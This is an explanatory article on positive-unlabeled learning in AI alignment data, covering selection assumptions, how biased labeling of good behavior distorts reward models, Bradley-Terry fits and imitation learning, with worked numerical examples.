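# Non-random selection of which good behaviors get labeled in alignment data

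## What is positive-unlabeled learning, and what does "selected completely at random" assume?

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is machine learning from data in which some positive examples are labeled and all other examples, positive or negative, are unlabeled. The learner has to tell positive from negative without any examples labeled negative. Medical records are a textbook case, because they list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Much of the data that developers use to align AI systems (make them behave as people want) has the same form, because someone labels certain behaviors as good and leaves the rest unlabeled.

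Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold on a reply to attach a heart, the "Love" reaction, but only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a training set of one million examples from this traffic. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt and the chatbot's reply, labeled 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it did not. They oversampled replies with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the set, then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict which replies would get a heart.

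A 0 in this set means only that the user did not press the heart. The user may have disliked the reply, or may have used it and closed the app. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the chatbot's replies are good and that users give hearts only to good ones. Then 499 out of every 500 good replies have a 0. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that a satisfied user may read a useful answer and never copy it.

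In PU learning, a reply with a heart is a labeled positive, and the replies without one form the unlabeled pool, which contains both good and bad ones. A naive model is trained by treating every unlabeled reply as bad. This is a mistake only if someone reads the model's output as the probability that a reply is good, rather than the probability that it gets a heart. The model of Han and colleagues is an ordinary classifier for predicting hearts, and they present the heart as a proxy for satisfaction rather than a measure of it.

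### The models and the data

A reward model scores a behavior, and developers use the score to train another model or to choose among its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards from its environment. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model as replacing the environment's rewards with ones learned from human preferences. A value model takes a state or a partial behavior, such as a robot arm halfway to a cup or a half-written proof, and predicts how well it will end.

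Both kinds of model need examples of good behavior, which come in several forms. A demonstration is a recording of a person or a stronger model doing the task, and the learner treats the recorded behavior as good. A curated exemplar is an answer that someone picked from a larger set, or improved by hand, to show what other answers should look like.

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to turn these picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that answer i beats answer j depends only on the difference between their scores. That probability is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where r is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

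Comparisons fit the PU scheme less neatly than hearts do. A comparison gives some negative information because it records that one answer is worse than the other, though both answers may be good or both bad. Pairs that no human has judged have no such record. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies PU learning to pairs, treating those a human judge has ranked as labeled positives and the rest as an unlabeled pool of mixed quality.

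### Quality, propensity and the labeling probability

Let x stand for the features of a behavior, meaning everything the learner can observe about it, including the prompt, the text of the reply, and perhaps the type of conversation. The theory uses the following quantities.

- Quality, y(x), is the probability that a behavior with features x is good. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the features leave things out and because people disagree.
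- Propensity, e(x), is the probability that a good behavior with features x receives a label.
- The class prior, π, is the share of good behaviors in the whole population.
- The label frequency, c, is the share of all good behaviors that carry a label. It equals the average of e(x) over the good behaviors.

What the learner actually sees is none of these. It sees which behaviors have labels, and from that it can estimate the labeling probability s(x), the chance that a behavior with features x carries a label. A behavior is either good or bad, so

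P(labeled | x) = P(good | x) · P(labeled | good, x) + P(bad | x) · P(labeled | bad, x).

PU learning takes the last factor to be zero, since only good behaviors receive labels. The second term vanishes, and what remains is

s(x) = y(x) · e(x).

By the same reasoning, πc is the share of behaviors in the whole population that carry a label. For the hearts, πc is about 0.001, so with the invented π of one half, c would be about 0.002.

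The zero is also an assumption, and it fails when users misclick, a case Wang and colleagues say their method does not cover. Their model of copying is the identity above in different symbols. They write an observed copy as the product of a preference (whether the user likes the answer) and an action (whether the user is disposed to give feedback). Of the four possible combinations, only liking the answer and being disposed to give feedback produces a recorded copy, and the other three are indistinguishable in the log.

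A small s(x) can therefore mean that good behavior of this type is rare, or that it is common but people seldom label it. If replies of some type are labeled 9 percent of the time, quality could be 0.9 with a propensity of 0.1, or 0.1 with a propensity of 0.9. Most papers assume something about e(x) rather than address whether the data can ever separate the two factors.

### Selected completely at random

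The usual assumption got its name and its formal statement from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Labels are selected completely at random (SCAR) when every good behavior has the same chance of receiving one, whatever its features:

P(labeled | good, x) = P(labeled | good) = c.

In the notation above, e(x) = c for every x, so the features of a good behavior don't help predict whether it is labeled.

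The idea was older than the name. Elkan and Noto credit a 1998 paper by Denis with first making the assumption explicit, and they note that several later papers had relied on it, some without saying so. Their own addition was to treat "has a label" as a random variable of its own, separate from "is good". After that the central result takes one line. Put c in place of e(x) in the identity and divide:

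y(x) = s(x) / c.

So a developer can train an ordinary classifier to predict labels, treating every unlabeled behavior as a negative, and then divide its output by the constant c. If c is 0.002 and the classifier predicts a 0.0016 chance that a reply gets a heart, the reply has a 0.8 chance of being good. Rescaling is often unnecessary, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers can use the raw scores. Oversampling, as in the Meta data, is also harmless for ranking, because it inflates the predicted probabilities without reordering them.

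SCAR also makes the labeled positives representative. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of features among labeled positives is

p(x | labeled) = [e(x) / c] · p(x | good).

The ratio e(x)/c measures how over- or underrepresented behaviors of type x are among the labels. Under SCAR the ratio is 1 for every x, so the labeled positives are a representative sample of all good behavior. Anything a developer measures on them, such as typical length or mix of topics, also holds for the unlabeled good behaviors, up to sampling error.

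Elkan and Noto tested the method on artificial data and on protein records. They generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative artificial points, labeled 20 percent of the positives (c = 0.2), and estimated c as 0.193. For the proteins, the labeled positives were 2,453 records from TCDB, a specialist database of transport proteins, and the unlabeled pool was 4,906 records from the general database SwissProt. Earlier hand-checking had found 348 positives in that pool. A classifier trained on all the true labels reached 96.0 percent accuracy. The rescaled classifier reached 95.0 percent, and a variant that weights each unlabeled record by its chance of being positive reached 95.7 percent.

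That is close to full supervision, but about 88 percent of the positives in the protein data had labels, so non-random selection could distort the result only a little. By comparison, probably less than one percent of good chatbot replies get a heart from users.

### Selected at random, and selected not at random

In practice, positive examples are seldom selected for labeling completely at random (SCAR). *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) proposed a weaker condition, and *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) developed it into a scheme with three classes, of which SCAR is the strictest.

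Labels are selected at random (SAR) when the propensity varies with features the learner can observe but, among behaviors with the same features, does not depend on how likely the behavior is to be good. The copying data of Wang and colleagues are an example from alignment. Users often copy a satisfying answer to a factual question because they want it for a document, but they rarely copy a reply in open conversation, however much they enjoyed it. The type of conversation is visible in the log, so the learner can in principle account for it.

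Suppose half of the good replies are factual answers and half are conversational, and users copy 40 percent of the good factual answers and 5 percent of the good conversational ones. The label frequency is then 22.5 percent, and eight out of nine labeled positives are factual answers, even though only half of the good replies are. Selection is still completely random within each type. SAR with a few discrete features amounts to SCAR within each group, with a different c for each.

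Selected not at random (SNAR) covers all remaining cases, in which the propensity depends on how likely the behavior is to be good even after accounting for the observed features. Bekker and colleagues give the example of a moderately interesting web page, which a reader may like on some days and not on others, so the chance of a bookmark depends on how interesting the page is. In alignment, an annotator might run each program that a coding model has written and flag the ones that pass every test with ease, skipping those that barely work. A learner that sees only the text of the programs cannot observe the test performance that guided the annotator's choice.

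The boundary between SAR and SNAR is less firm than the names suggest. Bekker and Davis's later survey, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2020), defines SAR more broadly, as any propensity that depends on the features alone. This includes cases where clear positives receive labels more often than borderline ones, provided that the features determine how clear a positive is. The survey concedes that the assumption, defined this way, "essentially always holds" and is too general to learn from without further assumptions. The narrower 2018 definition is more useful here because it focuses on what the learner can observe. Adding the test results to the features in the coding example turns much of the SNAR problem into a SAR problem.

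### The likeness to missing data

Elkan and Noto based the name SCAR on a term from the statistics of missing data, and the other two names follow the same pattern. Statisticians call a value missing completely at random when every value has the same chance of being missing, missing at random when that chance depends only on things they can observe, and missing not at random when it depends on the missing value itself. For example, incomes in a survey are missing not at random if rich people tend to leave the income question blank.

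The parallel with the older missing-data taxonomy fails in one respect, because PU data never records that a behavior is bad. Whether the verdict is missing therefore depends on the verdict itself, however labelers choose which good behaviors to label. Bekker and colleagues point out that this makes every PU dataset "missing not at random" in the older taxonomy, including SCAR data. The "random" in SCAR refers only to selection among good behaviors.

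Survey statisticians and economists often correct a skewed sample by weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of inclusion. Weighting can't recover bad behaviors that have no chance of being labeled, so PU methods need a modified form of the technique, which the section on corrections covers.

A dataset can lack negative labels even when someone has examined the negatives. Bekker and Davis mention doctors who test both healthy and ill patients but record only the positive results. An annotation tool that stores approvals and discards rejections does the same thing, although a developer who controls the tool could keep the rejections.

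### One sample or two

PU datasets also differ in how the labeled positives and the unlabeled pool are collected. In the one-sample setting, some of the good behaviors in a single pool receive labels, and the rest of the pool is the unlabeled data. In the two-sample setting, the positives are collected separately, and the unlabeled pool is an independent sample of the whole population. Elkan and Noto call this a case-control study, a term from epidemiology. Their protein experiment was of this type, although they derived their formulas for the one-sample setting.

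In the one-sample setting, labeling removes good behaviors from the unlabeled pool. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the good share of the remaining pool as (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ). With π at 0.5 and c at 0.4, that share drops to 0.375, while in the two-sample setting it stays at 0.5. When they ran algorithms designed for two samples on one-sample data without adjustment, performance fell significantly, and they say published comparisons have mostly ignored this mismatch. The distinction hardly matters for data as sparse as the hearts, because removing one good reply in 500 barely changes the pool.

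The fraction of behaviors that carry a label also changes meaning. It estimates πc with one sample, but with two it reflects only how many examples of each kind someone chose to collect. The naive model's output then no longer equals y(x)e(x), although its odds (the predicted chance of a label divided by the chance of none) are still proportional to that product. Oversampling makes the two settings harder to distinguish. Anyone who computed πc from the Meta training file would get 10 percent, a hundred times the rate in the chatbot's traffic.

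Logs of user reactions are one-sample data, and so are batches of model outputs in which annotators flag the good ones. A curated set is one-sample if the pool it was chosen from is kept, and two-sample if only the chosen answers are. Demonstrations are usually two-sample, because a person or a stronger model produces them separately from the behaviors the learner will have to score. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes a similar setup. For each prompt, a large teacher model supplies one answer, which counts as the labeled positive, and the small student model's answers to the same prompt form the unlabeled pool. SCAR is a strong assumption here because it would require the teacher's answers to be distributed like the student's good answers, and there is no obvious reason to expect that from two models that differ in size and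 training.

In alignment data, the labeled positives come from demonstrations, curated examples, or annotators' and users' choices among a model's outputs.

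## What does a reward model learn when the selection is ignored?

People who label good behavior usually favor some kinds of it over others. A reward model that ignores this learns a mix of a behavior's quality and its propensity, which is the chance that it gets labeled if it is good. The naive model learns the product of the two, the standard positive-unlabeled (PU) correction gives that product divided by a constant, and the Bradley-Terry model learns a logarithmic version of it. The error remains even with unlimited examples and a model flexible enough to fit them all.

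### The naive model and the rescaled model

For each behavior, the naive model outputs a number g(x) between 0 and 1. Training usually minimizes the log loss, which is −ln g(x) if the behavior has a label and −ln(1 − g(x)) if it has none. Among behaviors with features x, a share s(x) have labels, so the average loss at x is

−s(x) ln g(x) − (1 − s(x)) ln(1 − g(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to g(x) to zero gives g(x) = s(x), which equals y(x)e(x). Squared error leads to the same answer. Dividing by the label frequency c, as the SCAR recipe prescribes, then gives

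y(x) · e(x)/c.

When the propensity varies, the factor e(x)/c is not 1 everywhere, so the rescaled model overrates every kind of behavior that people label more often than average and underrates the rest.

Suppose a chatbot has written 1,000 responses, users label some of the good ones, and the reward model's only input is whether a response is long or short.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 400 | 600 |
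| Good responses | 200 | 420 |
| True quality, y | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Propensity, e | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Labeled responses | 120 | 42 |
| Naive score, y · e | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Naive score divided by c | 1.15 | 0.27 |

Users labeled 162 of the 620 good responses, so c, the fraction labeled, is about 0.26. Short responses are better, yet the naive model scores long ones more than four times as high. Dividing the scores by c doesn't change their order, so long responses still wrongly rank above short ones.

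The rescaled score of 1.15 is still useful as a warning, because no probability exceeds 1. With plenty of data, a score that high means that c is wrong or that the propensity varies. But scores below 1 don't rule out either problem. If users labeled 30 percent of the good long responses instead of 60 percent, the rescaled scores would be 0.91 and 0.43, which look plausible but are still in the wrong order. The check also requires knowing c from another source. One estimator that Elkan and Noto proposed takes the highest naive score as c. Here that would be 0.30, so no rescaled score could exceed 1.

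### The unbiased PU risk

Many PU methods change the training loss instead of rescaling the output afterwards. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, set out the standard version, which they credit to du Plessis and colleagues. Let ℓ₊ be the loss on a behavior when the right answer is "good" and ℓ₋ the loss when it is "bad". With every verdict known, the risk (the expected loss) would be

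R = π · E_good[ℓ₊] + (1 − π) · E_bad[ℓ₋].

The learner has no examples of bad behavior with which to compute the last term. But the whole population is a mixture of good and bad, so the loss on the bad part equals the loss on everything minus the loss on the good part:

(1 − π) · E_bad[ℓ₋] = E_all[ℓ₋] − π · E_good[ℓ₋].

Substituting this, and letting the labeled positives stand in for all good behavior, gives the unbiased PU risk:

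R_PU = π · E_labeled[ℓ₊] − π · E_labeled[ℓ₋] + E_all[ℓ₋].

The last term computes the loss as if the entire population were bad, and the middle term subtracts the part of that loss that comes from good behaviors. If SCAR holds and π is known, the expected value of this formula is exactly R. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses the formula to fit language models to individual users.

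In their benchmark of positive-unlabeled (PU) algorithms, Wang and colleagues derive a corrected formula for one-sample data. It is equivalent to putting the labeled positives back into the unlabeled pool before averaging over all examples.

Flexible networks cause a different problem. The last two terms of R_PU together estimate a loss on bad behavior, which can't be negative, but on a finite sample the estimate can be. Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. The training risk fell below zero while the risk on new images rose. Their remedy is the non-negative PU risk:

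R_nn = π · E_labeled[ℓ₊] + max{0, E_all[ℓ₋] − π · E_labeled[ℓ₋]}.

In the same experiment, it ended with a lower test risk than both the unbiased version and an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives.

The propensity appears in neither formula. To find what the unbiased risk returns when selection is biased, recall that the labeled positives follow the distribution of good behavior multiplied by e(x)/c. By Bayes' rule, π · p(x | good) equals y(x) · p(x), so

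π · p(x | labeled) = p(x) · y(x)e(x)/c.

Write a(x) for y(x)e(x)/c. Collecting everything that R_PU charges to a behavior with features x leaves

a(x) · ℓ₊ + (1 − a(x)) · ℓ₋.

This is the loss of a fully supervised classifier in a population where the share of good behavior at x is a(x) instead of y(x). With log loss, the minimum is at g(x) = a(x) whenever a(x) lies between 0 and 1. Minimizing the unbiased risk therefore gives the same wrong value as rescaling the naive model.

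Knowing π exactly doesn't help, because the average of a(x) over the population is already π. In the example, 0.4 × 1.15 + 0.6 × 0.27 gives 0.62, which is the true share of good responses. A developer who compared the model's average predicted quality with a trusted value of π would find that they match exactly. The error is entirely in how the model splits that total between long and short responses.

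For the long responses, a(x) exceeds 1, so the weight on ℓ₋ is negative, and under the log loss the model can lower the risk without limit by pushing its score toward 1. Biased selection, like overfitting, can therefore make the risk negative, and it can do so even with unlimited data. The max in the non-negative version stops the fall in both cases, so it may also hide a symptom of biased labels.

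Kiryo and colleagues propose training with the sigmoid loss, which is bounded. With this loss, the unbiased risk is lowest when the model accepts every kind of behavior with a(x) above one half and rejects the others. In the example, minimizing either the unbiased risk or its non-negative version produces a model that accepts all long responses and rejects all short ones. This model classifies 380 of the 1,000 responses correctly, whereas one that accepted everything would classify 620 correctly.

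Experiments with deliberately biased labels give no evidence that the standard correction, non-negative positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, protects against the bias. In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on six image and tabular datasets. They labeled a tenth of the positives and made some kinds of positive more likely to be labeled than others. They measured AUC, the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative, which is 0.5 at chance. Naive training beat non-negative PU learning on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10 photographs, naive training scored 0.80 and non-negative PU learning scored 0.48.

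We can infer little about selection itself from the size of that gap. In theory, a(x) and s(x) rank behaviors identically because they differ only by the factor c. Most of the gap probably comes from having only 25 to 100 labeled positives in the training sets and from using the non-negative risk, which is not designed for ranking.

### Pairwise comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, annotators may favor one kind of answer for reasons unrelated to its reward. Let rᵢ be the true reward of answer i, and let eᵢ now stand for how readily annotators pick an answer of its kind, apart from that reward. If the chance of picking an answer is proportional to exp(r) · e, then

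P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ)eᵢ / [exp(rᵢ)eᵢ + exp(rⱼ)eⱼ] = σ[(rᵢ + ln eᵢ) − (rⱼ + ln eⱼ)].

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r + ln e in place of the reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a more general result. If annotators respond to the true reward with strength β and also have a default liking b for certain answers, such as those in a familiar format, the model fits βr + b exactly. Setting β to 1 and b to ln e gives the formula above.

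If annotators are six times as ready to pick a long answer as a short one, the same ratio as in the example, the long answer starts with an advantage of ln 6, or about 1.79. A short answer whose true reward is higher by 1 should win 73 percent of comparisons, but it wins only 31 percent. In Xing's terms, the order of a pair reverses whenever the difference in default liking outweighs the difference in reward.

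The usual statistical guarantees do not prevent this bias. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds the classical conditions that the scores are determined only up to an additive constant, and only if the comparisons connect all the answers to one another. The biased comparisons follow the model, so the guarantee applies, but maximum likelihood recovers r + ln e. More comparisons only make the estimate of that sum more precise.

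A reward model that relies on length may be fitting its data correctly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) makes this point about reward models trained on a public preference dataset, where surface cues predict which response the annotator chose.

The exact fit depends on the bias being a property of each answer separately. If annotators instead examine some pairs closely and others carelessly, giving each answer a single score generally can't reproduce their choices. Xing constructs a case with three answers in which the majority favors the better answer in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second-best answer above the best.

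### When the ranking survives

Whether biased selection reverses two kinds of behavior comes down to two ratios. If kind 1 is better than kind 2, the naive model ranks them correctly as long as

e₂/e₁ < y₁/y₂.

In the example, short responses are 1.4 times as likely to be good as long ones, so they would still rank higher if the labeling advantage for long responses were below a factor of 1.4. The actual advantage is a factor of 6, which reverses the order. The closer two kinds of response are in quality, the smaller the advantage needed to reverse them. For qualities of 0.95 and 0.90, a labeling advantage of 6 percent for the worse kind is enough. This is a problem for a reward model that has to choose among answers that are all fairly good.

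Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, based a PU method on the condition that no such reversal occurs anywhere. They call it invariance of order. As *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) states it formally, for any two behaviors,

y(x₁) ≥ y(x₂) if and only if s(x₁) ≥ s(x₂).

Labeling preserves the order of behaviors if one behavior is at least as likely to be good as another exactly when it is at least as likely to be labeled. SCAR guarantees this, but it is a much stronger assumption than necessary. Bekker and Davis prove that the order is also preserved whenever the propensity rises with quality, because both factors of s(x) = y(x)e(x) then increase together.

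A reward model can still rank behaviors correctly when the choice of which ones get labeled is far from random. If an annotator labels the clearest successes and skips the borderline ones, the ranking stays correct as long as the clearest are also the most likely to be good. The ranking may be wrong if the annotator favors long answers or ones in a familiar format.

*Arbitrary Positive Shift* infers from an experiment that the first kind of selection shifts the data only slightly. The paper followed the procedure of Kato, Teshima and Honda, drawing the labeled positives from the images of handwritten digits that a trained network was most confident were positive. Non-negative PU learning, which ignores selection, misclassified 8.8 percent of new images when trained with 3,000 unlabeled ones, and did better than the 2019 method built for this kind of bias.

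Fixing a wrong ranking requires information about e(x) that the naive scores don't contain, so correcting the scores one at a time won't work. Kumagai and colleagues tested a method by Gerych and colleagues that assumes the propensity is a linear function of quality. On all six datasets, its average AUC matched the naive model's to four decimal places. When a linear propensity rises with quality, quality is an increasing function of the labeling probability, so converting one to the other leaves the ranking unchanged.

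A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee calibrated scores or reliable thresholds. Suppose three equally common kinds of answer are good 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and people label the good ones at rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The ranking stays correct, but the rescaled scores are 1.38, 0.37 and 0.05. A developer who keeps only answers scoring above 0.5 as training data would discard the middle kind, even though most of those answers are good.

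Kato, Teshima and Honda say that their method identifies the classifier only partially. It learns to rank examples, but someone still has to choose an appropriate cut-off. The same problem affects anything that relies on the size of a score, such as a rule that sends low-scoring answers to a human, or a comparison of average quality between two products whose users label at different rates.

### What optimization does with the error

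Developers often use a reward model for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the chatbot's answers to a typical prompt are 40 percent long and 60 percent short, like the 1,000 responses in the example. The naive model scores long answers higher, so the system keeps a short one only when all n are short, which happens with probability 0.6ⁿ.

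| Answers sampled, n | Kept answer is long | Kept answer gets a label | Kept answer is good | Good, when choosing by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16.2% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 64% | 21.7% | 57.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 87% | 27.0% | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |

More sampling makes the answers worse, while the labeling rate rises from 16.2 to 30 percent. This rise would show up in the product's logs, because the naive score accurately predicts how often users label. A developer who tested the new system on live traffic and counted labels would conclude that it had improved.

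In this example, the model's only input is length, and long answers are still good half the time, so the damage is limited. A real reward model also uses features that track quality, so it would choose well among long answers. Whether quality or propensity has more influence on the choice depends on how much each varies. The logarithm of the naive score is ln y(x) + ln e(x), and the system picks the answer with the largest sum. Among decent answers, quality might range from 0.5 to 0.9, a factor of 1.8, while the propensity could easily vary by a factor of six or more. The top-scoring answer would then rank first mostly because of its propensity.

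Reinforcement learning can push further, because it changes what the language model writes. As Wang and colleagues describe it in their study of copied replies, training maximizes the expected score, often with a penalty for moving away from the initial model. If β is now the weight of that penalty, a standard result gives the best attainable model: the probability of each answer is its initial probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the total is 1. Insert the Bradley-Terry score r + ln e, and the multiplier becomes

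exp(r/β) · e^(1/β).

Training thus raises the labeling advantage to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, a sixfold advantage for long answers becomes a factor of about 60 million. A short answer whose true reward is higher by 1 gains a factor of only about 22,000. Together, these multiply the odds of writing the long, worse answer by more than 2,700. A larger β would reduce this effect, but it would also reduce any real improvement the reward could bring.

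Xing cites evidence that reward models generally degrade under optimization pressure, so biased selection is not the only possible cause when a heavily optimized model performs poorly. The optimizer also exploits random errors in a reward model, but collecting more labels shrinks those errors while leaving the ln e term unchanged. Xing makes the related point that uneven attention can make the Bradley-Terry target wrong even with unlimited data and before any optimization begins.

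Some biased selection is nearly harmless to optimization. Users copy factual answers far more often than conversational ones, but these mostly answer different prompts, and best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt. If the propensity e, the probability that a good answer gets labeled, depends only on the prompt, it multiplies all n scores equally, and the best answer still scores highest. In a Bradley-Terry model, ln e is then the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels.

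Reinforcement learning with naive scores is still partly affected by the selection. The exponent becomes y(x)e(x)/β, so a low propensity has the same effect as a heavier penalty. At the copying rates used earlier to illustrate SAR, the push toward better answers is one-eighth as strong in conversation as for factual questions. The language model would still improve in conversation, but more slowly or by less.

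### Good behavior that never gets a label

Reweighting can undo all of these errors if the propensities are known and none is zero. Bekker and colleagues observe that a labeled example with propensity e represents, on average, 1/e good ones. In the example, the 42 labeled short responses represent 42/0.1 = 420 good ones and the 120 labeled long responses represent 120/0.6 = 200, which exactly match the true counts.

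Suppose the chatbot also wrote 100 responses that asked the user a clarifying question, and users never label questions, however useful they are. The data would contain 100 responses and no labels whether 90 of them were good or none were. In both cases, the naive score and the target of the unbiased PU risk are 0. Reweighting can't correct this because there are no labeled examples to reweight.

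*Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies recommender systems, where users can only click on items the system has shown them. It recovers quality by dividing the labeling probability by the probability that the user saw the item, which gives zero divided by zero for an item nobody saw. Kumagai and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that e(x) > 0 for practically every positive, and they note that earlier work on biased PU learning makes the same assumption.

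A small propensity can have the same effect as zero in a finite dataset. The earlier guess was that users give a heart to one good chatbot reply in 500. At that rate, if some kind of good reply occurs 1,000 times in the data, there is a 13.5 percent chance that none of them has a heart. If one or two do, each counts for 500 replies, so one user's decision to give a heart can change the estimate a lot.

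*Arbitrary Positive Shift* measured what happens when entire kinds of positive examples have no labels. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Non-negative PU learning misclassified 5.5 percent of new images when all five odd digits had labeled examples, and 35.1 percent when only 7s and 9s did and the other odd digits appeared only in the unlabeled data. The digits 1, 3 and 5 make up about 30 percent of all images, so a classifier that rejected nearly all of them would be expected to have an error of about that size. In a similar test on newsgroup posts, leaving some topics unlabeled raised the error from 14.1 to 28.8 percent.

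Three other methods in *Arbitrary Positive Shift* kept the error on the digits between 7.1 and 9.4 percent. They could learn what even digits look like from a second unlabeled collection, in which the only odd digits were 7s and 9s. This works only if the even digits, which stand for bad behavior, look the same in both collections.

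## What goes wrong when demonstrations are the only labeled positives?

A demonstration depends on who made it as well as the task. A person who steers a robot arm to teach it to stack cubes can only show what they are able to do. They usually do it the way they are used to, in their own lab and in front of their own camera. If nobody in the lab ever grips a cube from the side, that grip has zero propensity to be labeled, however well it works.

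Large collections of demonstrations reflect these habits. Open X-Embodiment pools about one million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used it to train a reward model in *RoboReward*, but took at most 1,200 recordings from each contributing dataset. Many of those datasets are highly repetitive, and most of a dataset's recordings may come from a single scene and task.

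The demonstrator's skill also limits which problems get a demonstration. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, needed solved examples of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four whole numbers to make 24. They had GPT-5 attempt the puzzles and kept only the 131,000 it solved. The training and test puzzles both come from this set, so the measured accuracy doesn't cover the puzzles GPT-5 couldn't solve.

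Because demonstrations are usually two-sample data, the propensity has to be read as a comparison with the learner's own behavior. If p_demo(x) is how often behavior x occurs in the demonstrations and p_good(x) is how often it occurs among the learner's own successes, then

e(x)/c = p_demo(x) / p_good(x).

A grip that makes up 10 percent of the demonstrations and 60 percent of the learner's successes has a ratio of one sixth.

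### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. It trains two models against each other. The learner acts, and a second model, the discriminator, looks at a state x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1. Training pushes D toward 1 on demonstrations and toward 0 on the learner's behavior. In the version that Xu and Denil, in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, use, the discriminator maximizes

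E_learner[ln(1 − D(x))] + E_demo[ln D(x)],

and the learner's reward is −ln(1 − D(x)). Training alternates between the two models. Ideally it ends when the discriminator can no longer tell the learner from the demonstrator.

The discriminator is a naive model whose unlabeled pool is the learner's own behavior. With unlimited data, the best discriminator is p_demo/(p_demo + p_learner), where p_learner(x) is how often the learner reaches x. The reward is then

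ln(1 + p_demo(x)/p_learner(x)).

A state that never occurs in the demonstrations earns zero, the lowest possible reward, whether it is a failure or a success that the learner reached in its own way.

Suppose a robot learning to lift a cube fails in 50 percent of its attempts, lifts the cube with a grip from above in 20 percent, and lifts it with a grip from the side in 30 percent. The demonstrators grip from above in 90 percent of their recordings and from the side in 10 percent. The robot then gets a reward of 1.70 for a lift from above, 0.29 for a lift from the side, and 0 for a failure. The side grip gets about a sixth of the reward even though it also lifts the cube.

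The problem grows as the learner improves. Once it succeeds every time, p_learner equals p_good, and the ratio in the reward is exactly e(x)/c. The ratio no longer depends on quality, and the discriminator learns only how the demonstrators' successes differ from the learner's. Xu and Denil describe the same process without the formula. Early in training, the differences between learner and expert show how to do the task better. Later, the learner also completes the task, so the discriminator can tell the two apart only by features unrelated to success.

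In the two-grip example, the harm is mild because the learner can switch to the demonstrators' mix of grips and still lift the cube. But if the demonstrators recorded under different lamps, the learner can't change the lighting to match, so the discriminator can separate the two sources perfectly and everything the learner does gets zero reward. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) calls such spurious links between visual features and the expert label a critical vulnerability of adversarial imitation. Its method constrains the discriminator's training, and it clearly outperformed GAIL on robot manipulation from camera images.

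Some of GAIL's trouble comes from ordinary overfitting rather than selection. Xu and Denil held out some of the expert's demonstrations and tracked how the discriminator scored them. As training went on, it still classified the demonstrations it had trained on as expert behavior, but it misclassified more and more of the held-out ones. More demonstrations from the same expert should reduce this overfitting, but the data would still reflect that expert's habits.

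### Positive-unlabeled reward learning

Xu and Denil argued in 2020 that the discriminator should treat the learner's behavior as unlabeled, because it is a mixture of successes and failures. Their loss is the non-negative PU risk of Kiryo and colleagues, with demonstrations as the labeled positives and the learner's stored experience as the unlabeled pool. They let the estimated loss on bad behavior fall slightly below zero, to allow for noise in small training batches. If it falls further, the algorithm takes a step that raises it again. This prevents the discriminator from rejecting everything the learner does, which can happen in GAIL.

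They tested the method on three simulated tasks. A two-legged figure had to walk (50 demonstrations), a robot arm had to lift a toy banana (50), and the same arm had to stack a red cube on a blue one (200). The demonstrations came from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning. The main baseline was GAIL with heavy image augmentation, such as flipping and cropping, because plain GAIL overfitted from the start on the lifting task and learned nothing.

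The results are learning curves averaged over five runs. On walking, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, the PU method also came close to the expert, learned much faster than augmented GAIL and reached a higher peak. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The PU method peaked well above GAIL but fell short of the best possible performance. On both arm tasks, the PU method's performance eventually levelled off and declined.

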